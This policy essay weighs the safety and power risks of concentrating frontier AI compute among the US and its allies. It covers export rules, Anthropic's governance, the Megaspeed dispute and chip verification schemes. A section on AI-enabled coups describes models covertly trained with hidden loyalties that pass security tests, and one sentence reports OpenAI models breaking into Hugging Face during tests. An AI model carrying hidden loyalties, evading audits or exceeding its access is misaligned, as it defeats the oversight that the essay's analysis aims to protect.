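The bloc's weaker members would have reason to worry too. If 51 of 100 equal economies left the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 could then do the same to the remaining 25. Forethought suggests that a shared ideology such as democracy might prevent this.

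### Companies and governments

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Chinese companies own some of the remainder, so the five firms' share of allied-owned compute must be higher than 71%.

*Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on supply-chain chokepoints, draws on the economist Luigi Zingales to argue that market power gives a company both the money and a reason to influence politics, and that this influence then helps protect its market power. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) adds that a state dependent on a few suppliers of chips and cloud services may struggle to enforce its own rules or keep essential services running.

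The US government still has more power than AI companies, as Anthropic's clashes with the Commerce Department and the Pentagon showed. Smaller countries have less leverage over these companies, and the November 2026 rule may reduce Malaysia's further by favouring American-owned data centres over local ones. If a Malaysian regulator wanted to penalize an American company, that company might own most of the country's advanced computing.

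### Four votes out of seven

Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion when it went public in November 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Under the terms in its October filing, investors who bought the shares have almost no say in how the company is run.

Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that a company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders holds a single "Class F" share, which carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything shareholders decide. New share sales can't dilute this voting power. Public shareholders divide the other 49.9% and, according to the filing, "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". Amazon and Google mainly hold non-voting shares.

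The seven founders each own about 240 million ordinary shares, which together make up roughly a tenth of the company. Each has pledged to give away 80% of this stake. Together they would then own about 2% of Anthropic and still control 50.1% of the vote. Any four of them can decide how to cast that 50.1%. If they can't form a majority, the Class F votes follow the split among public shareholders. The special share disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

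A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects most of Anthropic's board. At the time of the filing, it had four trustees and one empty seat. One trustee, Richard Fontaine, runs CNAS, which supports chip controls. The trust limits the founders' power only by choosing directors and giving advice. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy.

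This share structure may protect safety work from impatient investors, and it isn't unusual. Of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of shares. But investors can't remove the founders if their judgement turns out to be bad. At an office software company, that would mainly hurt the investors, while at a frontier AI company it could also hurt the public.

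Under Amodei's plan for pacing AI, company leaders would act before governments imposed any limits. Karpf, who thinks Amodei is sincere, objects to giving them that role. He argues that bank supervisors can work inside banks because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Evaluators invited by a company have no such backing. If they earn a fifth as much as the engineers at the next desk, he says, they will eventually apply for jobs at the company. He compares the likely result to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before Enron collapsed in a fraud scandal.

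The prediction about pay is untested, but the point about authority doesn't depend on it. Karpf quotes another critic, SE Gyges, who says the evaluator METR has no power over Anthropic that the company can't revoke. Concentration makes this worse, because an evaluator that falls out with one of five frontier developers has only four left to work with.

### Would wider access put power in better hands?

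Defenders of the controls reply that spreading compute can strengthen the wrong people. When the United Arab Emirates imports advanced chips, another government gains frontier compute, but its citizens gain no new way to restrain it. AI could also make non-democratic regimes more stable. And if one careless developer can cause a disaster, each new developer adds some risk, however well the others behave.

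Wider access to compute helps guard against domination when the new holder is independent of the existing ones and accountable to its own people. China is independent but not accountable. Britain is accountable, but it relies so heavily on American technology that it might hesitate to use its influence. This is a good argument against selling chips to every buyer, but it doesn't explain why Brazil, a democracy with no frontier developer, now needs a licence.

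### Can the leaders share what they gain?

A second answer is that the leaders could share the benefits of AI without sharing the compute. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes an AGI project modelled on Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. The United States would run the project day to day, and its partners would have real influence over a small number of decisions. Forethought also thinks the first project to build AGI might become a de facto world government, so it wants democracies to build AGI together under temporary rules, and to give other countries large benefits and credible assurances about their sovereignty.

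By contrast, the White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) says the administration is pursuing "global dominance through technology exports". It compares AI to the Industrial Revolution, which let some countries pull far ahead of others. Exports do spread access. Cutting off foreign customers is expensive because American developers earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, but the government still did so in June 2026.

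Satellite navigation shows why assurances may not be enough. The United States let the world use GPS, but for years it deliberately degraded the civilian signal, and it kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe built Galileo despite decades of alliance with Washington, while Russia revived its own system and China built another. Woodward and Rogoyski expect a similar scramble over AI. Few countries could afford to compete, though, because a frontier developer has to spend more every year to keep up.

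Sharing benefits can make other countries richer and healthier without giving them any power to refuse what the leader wants. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* argues that concentrated power is most troubling when people can't understand a decision, negotiate its terms, have it reviewed or switch providers. A promise of cheap access gives countries none of these abilities, but a share of the votes or a usable alternative would give them some.

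### Do rivals inside the bloc restrain one another?

Compute is fairly evenly divided among the leading American companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five of them were using in December 2025, measured in H100s. OpenAI had about 1.7 million, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta 1.0 million and SpaceX's AI division 0.6 million. OpenAI's share was about 28% of the five companies' total. A customer who dislikes one company's terms can go to another, and each company employs people who could recognize a rival's misconduct.

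But these companies depend on one another. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* lists Amazon and Google as Anthropic's main suppliers, and both are also its shareholders. SpaceX rents compute to Anthropic and Google. A supplier that objected to a developer's conduct could cut off its compute, which might be a useful restraint, but the supplier would lose a large customer.

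Rivalry also protects the public only while the rivals have similar capabilities. If one company automated its research and got far ahead, the others could no longer offer an alternative. Forethought suggests requiring the leader to sell cheap access to models just behind its best, along with the weights of any model trained with a tenth of its best model's effective compute. That would limit its lead over domestic rivals, but sharing the weights more widely would make them easier for China to steal.

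Another difficulty is that companies that agree to slow down AI have to stop competing on speed. All five companies also answer to the US government. They can restrain each other, but they can do much less to restrain the government, which can withhold licences and contracts from any of them.

### How many is enough?

The best number of frontier compute holders for keeping a pause is smaller than the best number for preventing domination. Suppose again that each holder has an independent 5% chance of breaking a pause in a given year, and that if one holder tries to dominate the world, each of the others has an independent 60% chance of stopping it.

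| Independent holders | Chance that someone breaks the pause in a year | Chance that nobody stops a bid for domination |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 100% |
| 2 | 9.8% | 40% |
| 3 | 14.3% | 16% |
| 4 | 18.5% | 6.4% |
| 5 | 22.6% | 2.6% |

If a broken pause and an unchecked bid for domination count equally, the total danger is lowest with four holders. The best number falls to two if a broken pause counts ten times as much, and rises to six if an unchecked bid for domination counts five times as much. These weights have to reflect both how likely anyone is to attempt domination and how bad success would be. Someone who thinks developers will probably lose control of AI should therefore want fewer holders than Forethought does.

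The answer also depends on whether the states holding the compute are independent. If every ally followed Washington whatever it did, five allied states would provide no more protection against American domination than one, but any of them might still break a pause. Protection could then come only from people and governments outside the group, or from courts, voters and rival companies within it. Chip controls weaken the Chinese government, the power most able to resist the United States and also one that many people would least like to see dominate the world.

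A treaty could reduce the number of decision-makers without putting one of them in charge. Under the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, the United States and China could each block the other. An allied bloc that left China far behind would have no outside rival of equal power, so preventing it from abusing its power would depend much more on the institutions of its leading state.

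## What if the leading state is badly governed?

If a few allied states hold nearly all frontier compute, and the companies that use most of it answer to the US government, other countries' safety depends heavily on how the United States governs itself. The safety case therefore requires the American government to stay accountable and keep its policy steady, though supporters of the case seldom say so. Accountability means that voters, courts, legislators or journalists can expose, overrule or remove the people who control AI. Policy must be steady because a lead won't protect anyone for long if later officials sell it off.

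### How likely does good government have to be?

Let q be the chance that the leading state stays both accountable and steady through the dangerous years. Three more numbers give the chance of a catastrophe:

- h1 if compute is concentrated and the leader is well governed in this sense
- h2 if compute is concentrated and the leader is not
- hd if compute is dispersed among many states

Concentrating compute carries a total risk of q × h1 + (1 − q) × h2. That is lower than hd only if

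q > (h2 − hd)/(h2 − h1).

Suppose concentrating compute carries a 5% risk if the leading state is well governed and a 40% risk if it is badly governed, while dispersing compute carries a 15% risk. Concentration is then safer only if the probability that the leading state is well governed exceeds 71%. If that probability is 80%, the overall risk from concentration is 12%, and if it is 60%, the risk is 19%. If a badly governed leader carried a risk of only 20%, the probability of good governance would need to exceed only 33%.

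All these inputs are invented, and the answer is sensitive to them. With h1 kept at 5%, the lowest acceptable q is:

| Risk if dispersed (hd) | h2 = 20% | h2 = 40% | h2 = 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67% | 86% | 91% |
| 15% | 33% | 71% | 82% |
| 25% | Any q will do | 43% | 64% |

People who mainly fear reckless or hostile states will choose a high hd and accept a fairly unreliable leader, while those who mainly fear tyranny will choose a high h2 and demand near certainty that the leader is reliable. Much of the disagreement over chip controls could come from different choices of these two numbers, even among people who agree about American politics.

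The formula leaves out several things. One is that q combines two conditions, accountability and steadiness. If the two are independent and each has an 80% chance, q is only 64%, which is too low in the first example.

But a government that wavers is less dangerous than one that nobody can remove. Suppose an accountable but unsteady government lets enough chips leak that the risk returns to the dispersed level of 15%. If a is the chance of accountability and s is the chance that an accountable government is also steady, concentration is safer when

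a > 25/(25 + 10s).

If policy is certain to be steady, the threshold for a remains 71%. If the chance of steadiness is 50%, the threshold rises to 83%. Unreliable policy therefore makes accountability more important, because it reduces the benefit that offsets the risk of tyranny.

The formula also leaves out how long the policy lasts. A country with a 5% chance of losing accountability each year has a 74% chance of keeping it for six years and a 70% chance of keeping it for seven, so a policy that passes the 71% test for a short emergency can fail it for a long one. And q may depend on the policy itself. Control of most of the world's compute is worth more than control of a fifth of it, so more people may try to capture the government that holds it.

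The formula overstates the case against concentration because it omits the danger that a badly governed United States would also pose in a dispersed world. If dispersal carries a 14% risk when the United States is well governed and a 25% risk when it isn't, the threshold for favoring concentration falls from 71% to about 63%.

### The quarrel over Megaspeed

Nobody can measure q, but events in 2026 give some evidence about it. The evidence on steadiness comes mostly from a dispute over Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that American officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The dispute followed the 2025 reversals on the H20 and the Diffusion Framework, and it concerned rules that everyone in the administration said they supported.

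The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. In June 2025 Nvidia stopped selling to the company, American agents and Singaporean police inspected its sites, and the Justice Department later took the lead in a criminal inquiry, according to a joint statement from the two departments in ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). But Megaspeed stayed off the Entity List, so other suppliers could sell to it without the licence that a listing requires.

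A committee of several departments, led by Commerce, decides on listings. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that the Treasury, Defense and State departments and the US Trade Representative had wanted to list Megaspeed for months, "but Commerce has the pen" (Rogelberg, 2026, *Scott Bessent says Treasury wanted to blacklist Megaspeed 'for months'*).

According to unnamed sources in *Scoop* (Caputo and Curi, 2026), President Trump approved action against suspected chip diversion in May, in August and on 5 November, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick stalled each time. At the November meeting, Lutnick warned of a trade war with China, Trump told officials to go ahead, and Lutnick then offered to "develop some options and come back". The Commerce Department denied that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had confronted Lutnick over the company Megaspeed.

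These accounts come largely from Lutnick's opponents, and they don't clearly show a subordinate defying his president. One official said Lutnick had previously changed Trump's mind in private. Trump suggested that Lutnick might have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing, and said he understood both sides. The administration wanted to keep chips from China and protect a trade truce, but had never settled which mattered more.

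Officials didn't describe the policy consistently. On 13 November, Bessent said in an interview that Trump had made it very clear that China should get no Nvidia chips better than the H100 (Catalini and Rugaber, 2026, *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China*). But the published policy had allowed case-by-case sales of the better H200 since January, and about a week after the interview Bessent called the H200 the best chip China could buy. In June, officials had disagreed over whether a gap in the licensing rules had ever existed, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026).

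Enforcement had slowed well beyond this one company. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*, found from the official record that by 11 November the Commerce Department had added no company to the Entity List for more than a year. Former officials described "chaos" and a failure to act on evidence of smuggling in CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* (2026).

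The delay may have let many chips reach China. Rogelberg cites a report by The Information that Megaspeed and a Malaysian subsidiary shipped at least $7.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China over two years. At $50,000 a chip, that is 150,000 chips, enough for a large training cluster. Megaspeed said in December 2025 that there was no evidence of such exports, and it says it takes American export law extremely seriously.

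### How the November rule came about

Keeping frontier compute within a few allied states makes safety depend on how those states are governed. If the leading state's government weakens its safety rules or uses AI to suppress political opposition, countries outside the group may lack the compute to counter it. Its allies could limit this risk if they control enough of the chips, or of the supply chain that produces them, to threaten to withhold access. That threat would be credible only if they were willing to act on it, which may be difficult for allies that rely on the leading state for their own security.

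The Bureau of Industry and Security normally writes these rules itself, but it said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed this one. Shortly before that statement, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* had reported that Commerce was finishing such a rule. Both accounts could be true if the White House took over a draft that Commerce had already begun.

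The scandal explains the rule's timing better than its content. The House of Representatives had already passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, so the idea had broad support before the scandal became public. However, Morrison Foerster noted that the rule also contained changes that companies had not generally expected, with major implications for them.

Revell (2026) reported on 23 November, in *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal*, that Megaspeed was on the Entity List. If the Axios account is right, that was six months after Trump first approved action. Chinese models trail American ones by seven months on average, so a six-month delay matters for any plan that relies on that lead.

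This record supports a fairly low value for s. The United States eventually tightened its rules, but the timing depended on a personal scandal and on which cabinet secretary had last spoken to the president. A foreign government deciding whether to rely on American restraint, or an American laboratory deciding whether it can safely slow down, could not have predicted the result.

### The June directive

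The best evidence on accountability is the Commerce Department's June 2026 order, which required Anthropic to get a licence before providing its two most advanced models, Mythos and Fable, to any foreign person. This included foreigners living in the United States, so giving a German engineer in California access counted as an export.

The stated concern was cybersecurity. Woodward and Rogoyski write that the models' ability to find software flaws reportedly prompted the order. Anthropic withdrew both models worldwide for weeks, and the businesses and government users in allied countries who lost access had no contractual remedy. The department later authorized releases to specific trusted partners.

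There is a good safety argument for the government having this power. A state that can't stop the release of a dangerous model can't enforce a pause either. The order showed that Washington could act within days, which supporters of pacing might find reassuring.

The order was poorly matched to the danger, though. It restricted users by nationality, although American criminals can misuse a hacking model as easily as foreign criminals can. It also took a tool for finding flaws away from allied defenders who wanted to fix them. And it covered only who could use a finished model, so it would not have affected the internal tests during which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face the following month. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that regulators pay too little attention to how companies deploy and contain their models.

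The order also shows that American democracy, even if it works perfectly, does not make the government accountable to the other members of the bloc. American voters can punish a president who cuts them off from a useful technology, but a hospital in Leeds or a ministry in Tokyo that depends on the same decision has no vote.

### Secret standards and other conflicts

Outsiders can't judge whether the June order followed a consistent standard, because the administration's framework for frontier releases is still secret. The Center for American Progress, one of the groups demanding its publication, reports that members of Congress also want to see it and that plaintiffs have sued to obtain it. The Center thinks the framework probably can't stay secret.

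Secrecy matters more because the Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk that year, during their dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons. No public evidence connects that dispute to the June order. But without a published standard, outsiders can't tell whether the government is acting on safety grounds or punishing an uncooperative company, and other developers may become more obedient as a precaution.

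The Pentagon dispute is hard to judge. One view is that the government was defending accountability, because elected officials, not a private company's managers, should decide which lawful uses the armed forces make of AI. The opposite view is that a supplier's refusal to help with mass surveillance is one of the checks that keep a government accountable, and that a government weakens that check when it punishes such refusals.

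Companies can also influence the government. The administration reportedly considered acting against Chinese open-weight models after Moonshot released Kimi K3, but held back after American technology companies objected. Consulting industry is normal in a democracy, but when the resulting framework is secret, the public can't see who persuaded whom.

### How AI could help someone seize power

The failures described so far are those of ordinary government. A coup would be much worse. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a Forethought paper by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, explains how advanced AI could make one easier even in an established democracy.

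Anyone who seizes power today needs soldiers, civil servants and workers to cooperate, and the attempt fails if enough of them refuse. AI that can do their jobs weakens this protection, and the paper describes three ways in which that could happen:

- **Open loyalty.** A head of state or a military commander replaces people with AI systems that obey only that leader.
- **Secret loyalty.** Someone inside an AI company trains models to serve them covertly. The models pass security tests, help to build successors with the same hidden loyalty, and eventually run military or government systems.
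- **Exclusive access.** A few officials or executives keep the best models for themselves and use them for weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking until nobody can resist them.

The paper recommends rules against using AI for such purposes, audits that look for secret loyalties, and access to frontier models for several independent groups. It also advises governments to buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier.

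None of these routes requires chip controls, and a faction in Beijing could follow them too. But a large American lead could remove an outside check on a faction seizing power. In April 1996 Paraguay's army chief, Lino Oviedo, demanded that the president resign. Brazil, Argentina and the United States backed the president, and Oviedo gave way. Such pressure works when the plotters need trade, loans or protection from abroad. A faction that controlled far better AI than any other country would need much less from foreign governments and have less to fear from them.

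Suppose domestic institutions would stop nine in ten attempts to seize power, and foreign pressure would stop half of the rest. Then 5% of attempts would succeed, compared with 10% without foreign pressure. Foreign pressure stops far fewer attempts than courts and a loyal army do, but losing it would still double the share that succeed.

Americans could not rely on China to protect their democracy, and China might prefer a divided United States to a well-governed one. Close competition can also help a would-be autocrat, because leaders often use foreign threats to justify secrecy and emergency powers. A comfortable lead would weaken that justification. Allies are more likely than China to defend American institutions, but they depend on American chips and models, so a policy that gave them more independent capability would preserve more of their ability to check the US government.

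### Can a democracy correct its mistakes in time?

Supporters of concentration can answer that all governments make mistakes, and that democracies are better at finding and fixing them. The Megaspeed affair partly supports this claim. Newspapers exposed the dispute, members of both parties criticized Lutnick, and the government acted within weeks.

Congress kept pressing afterwards. Lutnick agreed to testify to the Senate banking committee on 10 December and then withdrew. *US Commerce Secy Howard Lutnick will testify on NVIDIA exports* (2026) reports that the committee's chairman, a Republican like the president, called the withdrawal "troubling and potentially telling" and said he was prepared to compel Lutnick to appear. The White House had initially told Lutnick not to attend, according to three people cited in EconoTimes' *Commerce Secretary Lutnick Agrees to Testify Over Nvidia’s China-Related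 Chips* (2026), but it later relented, and the hearing is now due on 17 December. Huang gave lengthy closed-door testimony to two House committees, CBS News' *Howard Lutnick to testify about Nvidia before Senate committee* (2026) reports.

A Chinese newspaper or legislator would be very unlikely to force a minister to explain a comparable failure. Chinese leaders can change course, as they did when they abandoned the zero-Covid policy in December 2022, but the public has few ways to make them do so and often can't learn what went wrong. This difference is a sound reason to give the United States a higher q than China.

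It is a weaker reason to think q is high enough. Trump and other officials received a classified warning about Huang's relationship in May, but public pressure began only in November. Courts can take even longer. That pace is tolerable for many policies, but chips that reach China stay there, and a lead of several months can disappear before a committee holds a hearing.

Error correction also does nothing to reduce h2, the risk under a leader that nobody can hold to account. Elections, courts and a free press make that situation less likely, but they can't repair the damage once someone has disabled them. Other countries' ability to resist matters most at that point.

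Nor does the comparison with China justify restricting Brazil, where voters, courts and newspapers can also correct a government's mistakes.

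## Could access depend on safety rules instead of alliance?

The United States could sell frontier compute to any country that met published safety conditions, ally or not. Brazil could qualify by passing a law and letting inspectors in, while an ally that did neither would lose access. Nuclear trade already works roughly this way. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty may not export nuclear material to countries without nuclear weapons unless the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors its use.

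### Belfield's four institutions

Belfield (2024) applied the nuclear model to AI in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. He proposed four institutions, with access to chips as an incentive to take part in each.

The first is domestic regulation of training runs above a compute threshold, which he puts at about 10²⁶ operations. The threshold uses compute as a proxy for risk because regulators often learn what a model can do only after training. A developer would notify the regulator before a run. Eventually, it would also have to argue that the run was acceptably safe, and the regulator could refuse permission, as regulators can for rocket launches. The developer would also have to protect its model weights, report how it used its data centres, and give independent testers access before release. If a company refused to comply, the government could stop it from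 building up a large cluster.

An International AI Agency would turn these national rules into common standards, check that states applied them, and help members share in the benefits of AI. Belfield expects it to grow out of cooperation between existing AI safety institutes. Auditors could do much of the checking remotely, for example by sending a mathematical challenge to a randomly chosen chip. If the chip answers late, it may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor can run this check without learning what the chip is computing.

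Under a Secure Chips Agreement, the states that make advanced chips would sell large quantities only to countries that complied with the agency's safeguards. They would start with a registry of chips, to which as few as six companies would report, then add random audits and security features in the hardware. The last step would be to refuse chips to states outside the system, though those states could qualify later.

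Finally, the United States, its democratic allies and the leading companies would form a partnership to pay for the largest training runs, much as allies share the cost of the F-35 fighter. The clusters would be in the United States. The US government would probably make the decisions after consulting its partners, who could withdraw if they objected. Belfield ranks this arrangement above a private or purely national project on legitimacy, safety and three other criteria, but last on feasibility.

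The first three institutions support one another. International inspectors can check compliance with domestic law, exporters can use their findings to determine who may buy chips, and governments have a reason to accept inspection because they need the chips. The partnership fits less well with the other three. Belfield suggests that chipmakers might eventually sell their newest chips only to the partnership for a time, and only allies could join it. A Gulf state that passed every inspection would then be limited to the previous generation, so access to the frontier would again depend on alliance.

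Belfield concedes that his plan would encourage states to smuggle chips, build their own, or find ways to train with less compute, but he argued in 2024 that existing controls already gave them these incentives and that smuggling was fairly small. Smuggling is no longer fairly small, given SemiAnalysis's estimate of the restricted chips now in China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators on 3 December 2026 that he believes smuggling is happening (Mollman 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

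Belfield also expects some states to resent his agreement. He thinks the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia could object to it for reasons similar to those of the NPT's critics, who say the treaty unfairly divides states that may have a dangerous technology from those that may not. They would have a good argument today, because without a federal law on frontier safety, the United States would fail the test it was applying to others. Belfield assumed that the United States would build on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, but President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

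### Chips that report where they are

Some later proposals would build part of the checking into the chips. Light travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond. If a trusted server receives a chip's reply within two milliseconds of sending a request, the chip must be within 200 kilometres of the server. The chip's owner can delay the reply, which makes the chip seem farther away, but can't make the reply arrive sooner.

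The chip signs each reply with a secret key. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a 2025 paper, identifies theft of this key as the main security problem, because another device at the approved site could use the stolen key to answer in the chip's place.

In March 2026, the American chip industry's trade association called tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Representative Bill Foster, who supports the Chip Security Act, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that the company could meet them (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible*, 2026). Nvidia has since said it will require specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to use a tool that verifies the identity and location of its chips (IANS, *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips*, 2026), though the requirement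 doesn't cover their American competitors.

Checking what a chip is doing is much harder than checking where it is. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) rates ten methods that governments or companies could introduce within about a year. It rates three location checks as highly effective: signal delays, site inspections, and short-notice demands that customers send back particular chips. It rates no check on use above medium. Auditing how much computing a cloud company provides to each customer is rated medium, and comparing a customer's declared use with its line of business is rated low.

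Most safety conditions concern how chips are used. A location check can show that a chip has not gone to China, but not that its owner tested a model before releasing it. The available technology is therefore better at enforcing access rules based on alliance than rules based on safeguards.

Future hardware could narrow the gap. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest chips that connect only to an approved list of other chips, which would make secret clusters harder to build. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, another 2025 paper, points out that honest buyers in countries the US government suspects of smuggling could use secure hardware to prove they were meeting their licence conditions. This could help a Malaysian cloud company that now needs a licence because of its location. Such devices might take one to two years to develop, and another year to produce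 and fit to existing chips.

### Inspected sites and shared projects

Governments could also let a country use chips only at sites open to inspectors. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would keep AI chips apart from most other computers, so that inspectors know what they are looking at. Its technical body could order a country to move its chips to fewer sites. The treaty would count a broken chip as working until officials certified its destruction.

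Inspectors don't need to examine every chip. If 1% of a cluster's 100,000 chips were missing, checking 300 at random would give a 95% chance of discovering that any were missing. But if fakes fooled the inspectors half the time, the chance would fall to 78%. Fakes are a real concern. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 indictment that accuses three men linked to the server maker Super Micro of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The scheme allegedly used dummy servers with serial-number stickers to replace machines already shipped there, and one defendant posed as a law firm's assistant during an inspection.

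Rival states might fear that inspectors would steal their secrets. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) argues that rivals managed this problem with nuclear weapons. Washington and Moscow told each other where their nuclear bases were, and countries have accepted cameras and inspectors near sensitive centrifuge designs. The problem may be harder to manage at data centres, because a model, unlike a missile, could be copied onto a portable drive.

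A jointly governed project would avoid many exports, because its members would share a cluster. The project would protect its members only as far as they could influence how it used the cluster. They would have more influence in Forethought's Intelsat-style project than in Belfield's partnership. A partner that had helped pay for a cluster in the United States could not take its share of the chips home if it left.

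### A Gulf state wants a cluster

Suppose the United Arab Emirates wants 100,000 advanced chips for a cluster in Abu Dhabi. The American rule of July 2026 shows how an alliance test works, and Belfield's design shows how a safeguards test might work.

| | Alliance test | Safeguards test |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The US Commerce Secretary, after consulting the Secretary of State and the national security adviser | An international agency monitors compliance, but exporting states control the shipments |
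| What they check | American security and foreign policy interests, including the buyer's record on export rules | AI law, risk assessments, security of model weights and chip records |
| What happens on a breach | Washington can withdraw approval, impose fines or prosecute | Exporters stop sales until the state complies, and might disable some chips remotely |
| Who could abuse the rule | American officials, and buyers with something to offer them | Exporting states, and companies that influence the standards |

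The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) attributes the decision to the UAE's defence partnership with the United States and its support for American interests, including in a military operation called Epic Fury. The bureau also cited Emirati promises to prevent diversion and to match investments in AI infrastructure with investments in the United States.

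*Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026) lets Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, receive advanced chips without a licence. The rule also covers eight American companies and, for now, the Emirati companies G42 and Core42. Those two must become American companies by 6 April 2027 or apply again. Becoming American would not by itself change how G42 tests its models or who can enter its data centres. The rule sets no conditions on model safety, although G42 has published a safety policy that the bureau could have used as a starting point.

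The bureau also said it intends to look favourably on applications involving MGX, an Emirati state-backed investment firm. MGX had made a $2 billion investment using a digital currency issued by a company affiliated with President Trump's family, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren called for the Commerce Secretary to testify. The investment doesn't prove that MGX bought special treatment. But when officials can approve a buyer on broad foreign policy grounds, outsiders have no clear standard for judging whether the approval was proper.

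A safeguards test would give outsiders such a standard, but exporting states could still refuse chips to a country that passed. Large companies could also press for rules that only they could afford to follow. Belfield's safeguards mainly concern how developers train, protect and test their models, so a monarchy could meet them and still use its cluster to monitor critics, which the alliance test doesn't prevent either.

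Stopping sales after a breach would work slowly, because the country could keep training more dangerous models on its existing chips even as it fell behind the leaders. Belfield expects the threat to be effective because chips soon become outdated. If frontier clusters tripled in size every year, a country that had a leading cluster when sales stopped would have a ninth of the leaders' compute two years later. But Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, the old cluster could by then train models that would have needed nine times as much compute when sales stopped.

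Hendrycks and colleagues also propose chips that need regular permission to keep running, which would allow a faster response. But whoever gave that permission could also shut down the chips of a country that had followed the rules. Belfield discusses dividing control, so that a large training run starts only if several parties approve it.

### Would China qualify?

In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security published conditions for selling H200s and comparable chips to China. The exporter must show that the sales won't delay American orders, and it may ship to China no more than half as many units of a chip as it ships to American customers. The buyer must screen its remote users, and an American laboratory must confirm the chip's specifications. These conditions do not cover the safety of the models the buyer trains.

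A Chinese developer could therefore meet the conditions without taking safety precautions, and would get no credit for taking them. Even a company that met every condition would get only a case-by-case review. The bureau also kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, though American inspectors could probably visit a data centre in Singapore more easily than one in China. One stated purpose of the conditions was to keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States.

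If Washington promised China equal access for meeting a safety test, it would be unlikely to keep the promise. At the hearing on 3 December, Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate banking committee, said the door must be locked on advanced chips going to China and "the key must be thrown away". Even Belfield expects the international agency to consist of American allies, without China, although he notes that his agreement could give China a way to regain access, which the 2024 controls did not.

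American policy towards China therefore rests more on rivalry than on how safely China develops AI. Someone who accepts the values argument can defend this, because a dictatorship could misuse a model that worked as its developers intended. But they would also have to explain why the armed forces of the United Arab Emirates, which is not a democracy, can buy advanced chips without a licence.

Defenders of the controls can raise the serious objection that nobody can yet verify a strategic rival's compliance well enough. A government with skilled engineers and physical access to thousands of chips is the most likely to extract a secret key from one. China also makes its own chips, so a laboratory there could do its declared work on monitored Nvidia hardware and train a secret model on Huawei chips.

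How much verification an agreement needs depends on how much harm undetected cheating would do. Suppose Chinese compliance gives the United States 1 unit of benefit, undetected cheating does 10 units of harm, and detected cheating does none because Washington stops it in time. If there is a 30% chance that China cheats, the agreement is worthwhile only if inspectors would catch the cheating more than about 77% of the time. If undetected cheating does only 3 units of harm, the threshold falls to about 22%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why people who expect AI to be decisive in a war demand much better verification than people who expect a gradual economic contest.

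The reply also justifies withholding chips from China only until verification improves, not permanently. If verification were Washington's only objection, it could name a sufficient standard and offer chips once China met it. The United States and the Soviet Union made their first arms control agreements in the early 1970s without perfect verification. Moscow would not accept inspections on its territory, so they relied on satellites and other intelligence to check compliance.

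Renting out compute would be a safer first step than selling chips. The November 2026 rule already allows case-by-case licences for data centres that serve Chinese companies. Washington could license one in Singapore on condition that inspectors monitored large training runs and the Chinese developer let outsiders test the resulting models. The chips would stay outside China, and the operator could cut off a customer that broke the rules. The developer could still take a finished model home, so outsiders would have to test it before then. Beijing might refuse even if it had no intention of cheating, because Washington could end the service as abruptly as it cut off allied users of Anthropic's models in June.
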